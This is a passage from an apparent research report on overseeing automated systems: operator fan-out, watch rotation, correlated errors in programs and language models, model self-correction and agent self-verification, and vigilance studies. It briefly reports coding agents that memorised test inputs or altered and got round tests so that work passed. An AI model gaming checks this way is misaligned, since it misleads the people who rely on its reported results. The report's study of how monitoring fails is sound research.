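In the example above, one minute of waiting before each intervention cuts the fan-out from 10 to 5.5. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Including these waits lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of automation. The smallest drop, 36%, was for the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

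The worst version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and stopped noticing the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 35 and 264 seconds suggests that a fan-out formula without a term for unnoticed problems will overestimate how many drones one operator can handle.

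An operator's average workload also doesn't show how often calls for help overlap. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from tests of one robot at a time, that ten robots would occupy between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. At the upper figure, if the robots need help independently of one another, two or more will need it at the same moment about 4% of the time. This matters less for a robot arm, which can pause safely, than for a car in a live traffic lane. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated vehicles past road works, found that remote operators who were alert and rested could handle several requests at once, within limits.

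Sharing calls among a team reduces waiting. Call centres use the Erlang C formula to calculate the chance that a caller has to wait. If one operator is busy half the time, half of all callers wait. If ten operators share ten times as many calls, each is just as busy, but only about 4% of callers wait because all ten are rarely busy at once.

The benefit disappears when one cause makes all the cars call for help at once. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) assumes that an automated car needs five minutes of help every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's cars disengaged from automatic driving in California in 2018. By the simple fan-out formula, one person could then cover nearly 4,800 cars. Using Erlang C and allowing for shifts, Goodall estimates that 19,072 operators could support all driving in the United States, or roughly one for every 600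 cars on the road. But about 147,000 of those cars are in Boston at any moment. In the extreme case where an emergency order or a jammed radio signal stopped them all, Boston alone would produce nearly eight calls for every operator in the country.

Even a single car can create a burst of work for remote staff. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, analyse a scheme in which a car approaching a difficult spot simulates what might happen next and sends the simulations to many remote workers, each of whom chooses a response to one simulation. More simulations prepare the car better but require more workers at once. In their model, a remote centre is still preferable to a safety driver in every car, provided the centre has enough staff for the bursts.

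Software agents raise the same problem when they act faster than anyone can review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer. When the work exceeds it, the organisation should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Otherwise reviewers keep approving actions they have stopped reading.

They also recommend planting known faults in the queue to see how many the reviewers catch, because real faults are too rare to measure this in a reasonable time. A reviewer who checks 500 actions a day, with one in 10,000 faulty, meets a real fault about once in 20 working days. Measuring the hit rate to within about eight percentage points takes roughly 100 faults, or 2,000 working days. Planting one fault in every hundred actions cuts that to 20 days. However, it also makes each flag more likely to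 be right. If a reviewer catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of sound actions, nearly half of the flags will be right during the test, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary work. The reviewer may therefore flag more readily during the test.

### How long a watch should last

Rotation replaces a tiring monitor with a fresh one who knows less about what has been going on. Shorter watches reduce fatigue but require more handovers, and the new monitor has to catch up after each one. A simple model illustrates this tradeoff, though its form is a guess and its numbers are invented.

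Let the extra miss rate, t minutes into a watch, be

at + b·exp(−t/τ).

The first term is tiring, which adds a to the miss rate every minute. The second is the newcomer's lack of context. It starts at b and shrinks as the monitor catches up, falling to about 37% of its starting value after τ minutes. Averaged over a watch of T minutes, the extra miss rate is

aT/2 + (bτ/T)(1 − exp(−T/τ)).

When the watch is several times longer than τ, the last bracket is close to 1, which leaves aT/2 + bτ/T. The first part grows with T and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest where its slope, a/2 − bτ/T², is zero, which gives

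T = √(2bτ/a).

If a = 0.001 per minute, b = 0.10 and τ = 5 minutes, a newcomer starts by missing an extra 10% of faults, and tiring adds one percentage point to the miss rate every ten minutes. The best watch length is √1,000, or about 32 minutes.

| Length of watch | Average extra misses from tiring | Average extra misses from lack of context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.5% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
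| 32 minutes | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 120 minutes | 6.0% | 0.4% | 6.4% |

The ten-minute watch is worse than the 32-minute one because monitors spend so much of it catching up. The two-hour watch is worse still, and by its end the monitor is missing an extra 12% of faults, which is more than the average for the whole watch. The exact length hardly matters between 20 and 50 minutes, where any watch comes within half a percentage point of the minimum.

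Because of the square root, the best watch length changes slowly. A better handover that halved b would shorten it to about 22 minutes. A slower return to full knowledge would lengthen it, to about 50 minutes if τ is 15 minutes, the shortest time that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves before a shift. A gap in coverage would also lengthen it. If nobody is really watching for one minute at each handover, the chance of catching a fault drops from the usual 80% to zero for that minute, and the best watch is again about 50 minutes.

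With the extra misses added to the original 20% miss rate, one action in 43,000 is faulty and gets through with 32-minute watches, and one in 38,000 with two-hour watches. On these numbers, a well-chosen rotation helps, but much less than a monitor who can recognise faults that look right. Depending on that ability, the figure ranged from one in 50,000 to one in 12,500.

Real values for b and τ are hard to obtain. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse movements when a person turned to a new drone, but not when that person had understood the drone's situation. The tiring term is just as uncertain, and both its size and its shape matter. Suppose the extra misses from tiring rise at the same rate for 30 minutes and then stay at 3%. A two-hour watch would then average 3.0% extra misses, slightly fewer than a 32-minute one, so there would be no reason to rotate people every half hour. Field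 measurements of time on task and handovers are needed to show which shape is more accurate.

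## Experiments on programs and language models that check their own work

A separately written program is a good check on another only if the two fail in different cases. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes the experiment mentioned earlier, which measured how often such programs fail in the same cases.

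Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their output with that of a reference program.

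Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much worse than the average suggests. Version 8 failed in 323 cases, and version 20, written at the other university, failed in every one of them, although it failed in fewer than one case in 1,000 overall. Comparing the two would have exposed an error in those cases only where their wrong outputs differed. The usefulness of a checker, whether it is a program or a person working behind an automatic check, depends on how often it fails on the cases that the other system gets wrong.

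About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when the computer rounds. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes. They suggested, among other things, that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same error.

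Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded that comparing versions may be less reliable than predicted by a calculation that assumes the versions fail independently, but they did not conclude that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

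### Asking a language model to reconsider

A language model can also check its own work through intrinsic self-correction, in which it is asked to look for mistakes in its first answer without any outside information. Huang and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on this method in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. According to Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Huang's team found that models often did worse after criticising and revising their own reasoning when the request contained no helpful hints.

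Revision can lower a score because it changes right answers as well as wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both effects in 29 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

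(1 − A)R − AH.

Revision therefore helps only if A is below R/(R + H). In two of Zhang's results, the models each repaired 35% of their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B spoiled 19% of its right answers on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but its score rose from 17% to 43% because it had few right answers to spoil. Llama-3.1-70B spoiled only 5% of its right answers to yes-or-no questions about a text, but its score fell by about one percentage point because it had started at 89%, just above its break-even point of 87%.

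The more accurate a model's first answers are, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before revision does more harm than good. If a model is right 98% of the time and corrects 35% of its errors, revision lowers its accuracy when it changes more than about 0.7% of its right answers to wrong ones.

Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and question set. On the yes-or-no questions, all five wordings of the request that Zhang compared lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, a model of similar size to Llama-3.1-8B scored 88% on GSM8K at the first attempt, so part of the large gain Zhang found for Llama-3.1-8B may come from a second chance to work through the problem rather than from finding a mistake.

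Other results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared correction methods on seven sets of questions in reasoning, mathematics and programming. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised average scores by between 1 and 8 percentage points on five sets, and by 22 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The average starting score on GPQA was 19%, below the 25% that guessing would give in its usual four-option form, so some of the improvement may come from answers that were badly formatted at first. Each set also had only about 100 questions.

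Tie and colleagues also tested one method, Reflexion, with and without outside tools. It raised the GSM8K score by 3 points with tools and lowered it by 19 points without them. Models already trained to reason at length generally gained little from extra correction and took longer.

### Errors planted in a model's own work

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has that knowledge but does not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. The simplest errors were statements such as "1 + 1 is 3".

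Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply / share corrected in the user's message).

A model that corrects 80% of errors in a user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%, because its correction rate is 75% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot among 14 models not trained to reason at length was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41%.

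Training data seem to explain much of this blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction. In most collections of polished answers used to train ordinary models, the typical example contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89% on average, without any training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

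Tsui planted the errors, so the 64.5% figure does not measure how often models overlook errors in everyday use. When models were shown errors they had really made, presented as somebody else's, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They could have corrected these errors but had missed them in their own output. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, in which case presenting the errors differently would not help.

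Silver and colleagues also planted errors, but in the middle of a calculation. Each of seven models began to solve a problem, and another model then altered the working, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. The first model continued from the altered text as if it were its own. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

| Model | Without a planted error | After an error in its own working |
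|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% |
| Nemo 12B | 88% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 42% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 89% |

The last two are reasoning models. R1 recovered from nearly every error, but QwQ's score fell to 24% when it had to continue work that a different model had started. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ corrects itself reliably only when the text is in its own style.

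Silver and colleagues conclude that even ordinary models can correct themselves more often than earlier work had implied. This is true of the larger models, but the three smallest failed on almost nine problems in ten. Silver and colleagues also acknowledge that the planted errors may have been unusually easy to find because the model itself was unlikely to make them.

### Are stronger models' errors harder to correct?

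Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, treated detecting, locating and repairing errors as separate abilities, much like the steps from fault to repair described earlier. Three models each attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and then reviewed their wrong answers.

| Model | First answers right | Own errors detected | Corrected after one request | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
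| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 | 114 of 168 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 | 90 of 148 |

Claude 3 Haiku detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, presumably because it solved some problems again without detecting the error in its first answer.

Li also claims that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which resist self-correction. After one request, DeepSeek-Chat corrected 17% of its errors, compared with 27% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 29% for Claude 3 Haiku. With only 30 errors from DeepSeek-Chat, this difference could easily be due to chance. Three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

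The results after three rounds are stronger evidence, since 20% is far below 68% and 61%. But the three models reviewed different problems. The 30 that a model with 94% accuracy got wrong were probably the hardest, and if a few had mistakes in the answer key, no model could have corrected them. The evidence that the errors were "deeper" is also weak, because each model classified its own errors, including Claude 3 Haiku, which usually failed to detect them.

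Li writes that hints about the error's location made all three models worse, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight errors with a hint and five without. The models generated the hints themselves, so the hints may often have pointed to the wrong step.

Results from three older models, each from a different company, cannot support a general claim about stronger models. A better test would compare several sizes of one model on the same faulty solutions and have people classify the errors.

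### A second model as the checker

Having a different model check the work avoids the problem of a model overlooking its own errors, but the second model may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. In one collection, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

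Random choice is a low standard for comparison because some wrong options are widely plausible, but a model that chooses the same wrong option as another is still a poor checker of that answer. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the increase among more accurate models. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error, and these cases make up more of a very accurate model's recorded errors.

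Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because a grader accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

Newer models show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote scored lower partly because of shared errors and partly because it gave weak models' answers the same weight as the best model's.

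In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and edit programs. Five agent systems, using 23 models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced 69 programs in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

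Changing the agent system or the programming language did not prevent this. Of the 158 pairs in which the two programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, 87 failed in exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this is not always the smallest circle that contains them, and it can be far larger when the points are nearly in a line.

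Ron and colleagues found that voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million cases for single programs to 131 across all possible groups of three. One very poor program accounted for more than half of the first average, so these figures make the gain look more general than it was. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The groups that did fail averaged about 415 failures, and none had more than 419. This suggests that nearly all of them failed because two or three members shared the same mistake, so the wrong answer won the vote.

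### Compilers, proof checkers and tests

A compiler, proof checker or test can provide evidence that does not depend on a model's opinion of its own work, but each catches only some kinds of error. A compiler checks that a program follows the rules of its language. One of Knight and Leveson's students forgot to set a function's result in some circumstances, which none of the compilers in the experiment checked for, and the program failed 607 times. A proof checker establishes that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules, but it cannot establish that the theorem expresses what the user wanted.

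Tests compare results with expected answers only for the cases that somebody tries. A program that fails 419 times in a million has an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests. A tester would need about 7,150 random tests for a 95% chance of exposing the fault, but an expert who suspected the circle calculation could expose it with one well-chosen case.

It also matters who writes the tests. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that type commands into a computer and read the results. These agents get real information from outside when they run a program, but they decide themselves what to test and how to interpret the outcome. For each task, the researchers identified the agent's first complete solution, recreated the state of the computer at that point, ran the official tests on it and compared the results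 with the agent's own verdict.

The agents checked their work in more than 99% of cases. They detected 61% of wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those, or about 30% of all wrong solutions. When the agents reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when they found no error, it was right only 52% of the time.

That last figure partly reflects how hard the tasks were. The averages imply that about 31% of first solutions were right. If 90% had been right and the checks had performed equally well, about 95% of the solutions that passed would have been right. A solution that passes is therefore less likely to be right on harder tasks, where an agent most needs checking.

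Checking was still worthwhile, as accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one, and every agent gained at least 14. By contrast, intrinsic revision often lowered accuracy in Zhang's experiments. The tasks and models differ too much to compare directly, but the results fit the finding by Tie and colleagues that Reflexion helped when models had tools and did harm when they didn't. A fair comparison would also give the unaided model the same number of attempts, because trying again can help even if the feedback is worthless. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that reported gains depend on the quality of the feedback and the resources that extra attempts use.

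In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the agents that repaired more of their errors also had higher final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. This does not fit well with Li's claim, although some correlation is automatic because every successful repair raises final accuracy.

Luo and colleagues also trained models to check their work better. A smaller model produced a solution, a stronger one took over to test and repair it, and the smaller model then learned from the stronger one's work. This raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. It also worked better than training on tasks the stronger model had done from start to finish, perhaps because the smaller model learned to repair the kinds of mistakes it makes.

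Even the models of 2026 often write tests that miss their own mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that wrote software for engineering calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for moving three-dimensional objects only on a cube one unit wide and aligned with the axes, a case so regular that it can hide many errors. GLM-5.2 relied on checks of general properties, such as whether a matrix is symmetric, which a wrong program can also pass. One program passed all its agent's tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. In 15 cases, the agent changed the program after testing it and submitted the new version without checking it.

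*VerifierBench* (2026) reports a similar problem when agents write the checking program itself. Sixteen of these checkers imposed a requirement that the task did not justify, such as accepting a repair only in certain files. For eight of them, the agent had tested the checker only on solutions that already met that requirement, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a program can also pass its tests and still be wrong if both are based on the same misreading of the specification. It cites experiments in which agents passed all the tests they could see but failed hidden ones, sometimes because they had memorised the test inputs. In others, agents altered or got round tests that conflicted with the specification. An external check is therefore most useful when somebody else wrote it, the agent cannot change it,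 and some of its cases remain hidden. Standards for critical software already require a similar separation between a program's developers and its verifiers.

### What short tests leave out

Most of these experiments use short tasks and start afresh each time, while an agent left alone for days builds on its own earlier results. Suppose a job has 50 steps, each with a 2% chance of an error. Without checks, the job is error-free 36% of the time. If the agent detects and repairs 30% of its errors, as in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, this rises to 49%.

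The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that repairs do no harm. In a long run, a later step may expose an earlier error, or many later steps may depend on it before anyone notices. A model's output also accumulates as it works, and in Tsui's experiment ordinary models overlooked errors most often in their own output. Reasoning models did much better, but Tsui limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so the experiment provides little evidence about a run that lasts a week.

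Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that experiments cannot show that separately written versions fail independently at those rates. Six of Knight and Leveson's programs passed a million tests without a failure, but this shows with 95% confidence only that each program's failure rate is below about three in a million. A program that handles one such case every second could still fail about every four days.

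Test conditions also stay the same from one case to the next, but during a long run other software may change, a password may expire, or the original instructions may go out of date. The experimenters had answer keys or reference programs to reveal errors that the system had missed, whereas an unattended agent may fail without leaving any sign. None of these experiments measured whether an agent that could not repair a fault would stop in a safe state and call a person.

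## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

When a system neither repairs a fault nor alerts anyone, only a person who happens to be watching can catch it. Psychologists have tested people in that position since the Second World War. In 1943 Norman Mackworth accepted a commission to find out why Royal Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. He studied the operators' working conditions and then reproduced them in a laboratory, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

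### Mackworth's clock test

Each observer spent two hours watching a pointer move round a plain white dial in equal steps, about one a second. Twelve times in each half hour the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report it. In results published in 1948, observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth.

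Nearly all of the decline came early. Hemmerich and colleagues report that most later studies also found a steep fall followed by a slower one or none. The earlier calculation of watch length depended on this pattern, because rotating people every half hour is pointless if the extra misses from tiring level off at 3%. In Mackworth's experiment, they levelled off at 10 to 12 percentage points. One observer watching for two hours missed 24% on average, compared with 16% for a fresh observer every half hour. Even with the extra misses from handovers assumed in that calculation, rotation would lower the miss rate by about seven percentage points.

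This assumes that a rested observer starts again at 16%, and Mackworth's other results suggest that this is roughly right. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline. Telling observers how well they were doing could also do this, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar clock, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

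### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

A falling hit rate may mean that the observer has become worse at telling signals from harmless events (lower sensitivity, or d′) or wants more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). In papers published in 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity.

In 1979 Parasuraman suggested that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. In one of his experiments, people heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, which they could judge from that sound alone. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Everyone reported fewer signals over time, but sensitivity fell only among those who had to remember the loudness and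 heard 30 sounds a minute.

A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) did not support such a narrow rule. It pooled results from 138 experimental conditions in 42 studies and found that sensitivity usually fell. The average fall was 0.71, measured in units of the unexplained variation in people's scores. For fast events that differed in some physical feature, such as brightness or loudness, the fall was 0.72 when people had to remember a standard for comparison and 0.74 when they did not.

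Even these figures may overstate the loss of sensitivity, because people in vigilance experiments rarely raise false alarms. Suppose an observer reports 84% of signals early in a watch and 72% later, with no false alarms among 1,000 harmless events either time. The formula for d′ does not work with a false alarm rate of zero, so analysts often enter half a false alarm instead, and d′ then appears to fall from 4.3 to 3.9. But a stricter criterion alone could explain the drop in detections. It would also lower the true false alarm rate from one in 2,000 to roughly one in 9,000, but 1,000 events are too few to show that difference. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) also criticises common vigilance tasks for producing too few false alarms.

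Thomson and colleagues tested the objection that rare false alarms can make sensitivity appear to fall. They showed people a series of words and asked them to respond to the names of four-legged animals. Most of the other words named everyday objects, but one group also saw the names of creatures without four legs, which produced enough false alarms to measure. The team compared responses to the two kinds of animal name and found that the criterion for responding became stricter over time but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that rare false alarms can have this effect, but they think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

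An observer may also stop attending for a moment, which psychologists call a lapse. Researchers can separate lapses from the other two changes by plotting the hit rate against signal strength. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep, and a stricter criterion shifts it towards stronger signals. Lapses lower its maximum, because the observer misses even obvious signals. The first experiment analysed this way showed all three changes. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies found consistent evidence only for a stricter criterion and more lapses.

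These causes need different remedies. A clearer display may help someone who struggles to tell a fault from normal variation, but it will not help someone who has stopped looking.

### Why monitoring declines

Depletion theories hold that monitoring takes continuous mental effort and uses up a limited capacity faster than the observer can restore it. Understimulation theories hold that the task is too dull to keep observers' attention, so their minds wander. Effort-saving theories hold that observers could still do the work but reduce their effort because they gain so little from it.

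Grier et al. (2003) tested whether mindlessness explains the decline in vigilance. They compared an ordinary vigilance task with one designed to make responding routine, in which people pressed a button for every harmless event and held back when they saw a signal. Performance declined on both tasks, and people found both equally demanding and stressful. Grier et al. concluded that effortful attention describes vigilance better than mindlessness does.

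This is evidence against the idea that observers' attention drifts because the job requires too little of them. It does not show whether they run out of capacity or save effort, since people who find the work tiring also have a reason to do less of it. A better test would offer a large reward late in the watch. If observers had run out of capacity, the reward should make little difference, but if they were saving effort, their performance should recover. Mackworth's results are mixed. Feedback improved his observers' performance, which suggests that they had effort in reserve, but encouragement alone did not.

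*Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) suggests that depletion better explains the decline in vigilance during busy monitoring, while understimulation better explains it in a quiet sector of airspace or on a night shift. Klein and Feltmate describe a similar decline in jumping spiders, which caffeine reduced, so some of the decline may not require anything like human boredom. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) still treats the cause as a central open question after more than 75 years of research.

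Part of the decline may reflect learning. If observers start by overestimating how often signals occur, they will report fewer as they discover how rare the signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies supports this account, according to Klein and Feltmate. It also suggests that people can miss a fault because it is rare, even without a long watch.

### When targets are rare

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of other objects. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses as targets become rarer the prevalence effect.

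The first table in this report uses an assumed hit rate of 90% at every prevalence, so the monitor misses 100 of 1,000 faults at 1% prevalence. At the miss rate Wolfe and his co-authors found for that prevalence, the monitor would miss 300.

Missing more faults when they are rare is partly sensible, since the best criterion for reporting a fault is usually stricter then. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays that contained a target from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms rose together as targets became more common, as they would if people were adjusting their criterion. But the volunteers in Wolfe's experiment also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare, and someone who stops before reaching a tool misses it without weighing the evidence for it.

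### Watching automation that usually works

People who supervise automation often have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. The participants had to step in when the system missed an engine malfunction. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, and alternated every ten minutes between a high share and a low one for others.

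After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied in reliability. When participants only had to watch the engines, they caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the automation was. The participants with other tasks therefore missed failures because they had stopped looking at the engines often enough, not because the failures were impossible to see.

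Psychologists call this reduced checking "automation complacency". Checking a reliable system less often can be a reasonable use of time, depending on how rare the failures are and how much harm they do, although the word "complacency" suggests carelessness. In a related problem, automation bias, a person accepts an automatic recommendation instead of looking for other evidence.

Even after people notice that automation has failed, they can be slow to take over. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment in which people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. The system did varying amounts of the work and then failed. People who had only watched it took longer to make their next decision than people who had been making decisions themselves. They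 had seen the relevant information but understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Fading skill could hardly have been the reason because the experiment was short, whereas Bainbridge's operators also had months in which to lose their skills.

In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of having little to do from the effect of monitoring for a long time. They had 12 people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The participants watched the altitude, speed, heading and flap position for large changes, and judged whether each change went in the same direction as the previous one. The gap between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds.

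People responded more slowly after a longer wait. Responses were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest wait than after the shortest, if the estimates are in seconds. Their eyes also moved less, and they looked at each point for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, which usually indicates falling vigilance, but they did not answer more slowly or less accurately.

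This last result seems to contradict Mackworth's, but the experiments differed. The autopilot made a large change about every 35 seconds, while Mackworth's pointer made a double jump every two and a half minutes on average. Ficarella and colleagues also gave people a break halfway through. More importantly, they left out the trials in which people did not respond, roughly a tenth of the total. Some of those were presumably missed changes, which a vigilance study most needs to count. The experiment shows that waiting and time on task affect the eyes differently, but it gives only weak evidence that 90 minutes of monitoring does no harm.

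### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

The signals in all of these experiments were simple, whereas someone who supervises a coding agent has to judge work that may look complete and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The users said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, while others realised it only afterwards, such as one who found that an AI system had cited an article that did not exist.

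The researchers then asked 36 people who knew some Python, a programming language, to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the check did not catch. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They did three tasks, one of each kind, saw their results, and then did three more.

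The researchers analysed 71 silent defects, after excluding one task that a participant never started. Participants resolved 28 (39%). The table shows how far they got with each defect.

| Outcome | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
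| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Resolved the defect in another way | 2 |

Most participants checked the agent's work, but in 34 of the 43 unresolved cases they never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. One task asked for a program to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A supervisor told only to "check more carefully" may repeat the wrong test.

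The earlier calculation assumed that a monitor behind a good automatic check would miss 80% of the faults that got through. In this experiment, participants failed to resolve 61% of such faults. At that rate, a supervisor would reduce a machine's faults from one in 10,000 actions to about one in 16,500. This is not a general rate, though, because success depended heavily on the task. Participants resolved 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

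Participants' confidence ratings were little help in identifying unresolved defects. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. Of the 16 people who resolved only one of the two silent defects, ten gave a higher rating for the task they got right, but the ratings were not very useful for comparing different people.

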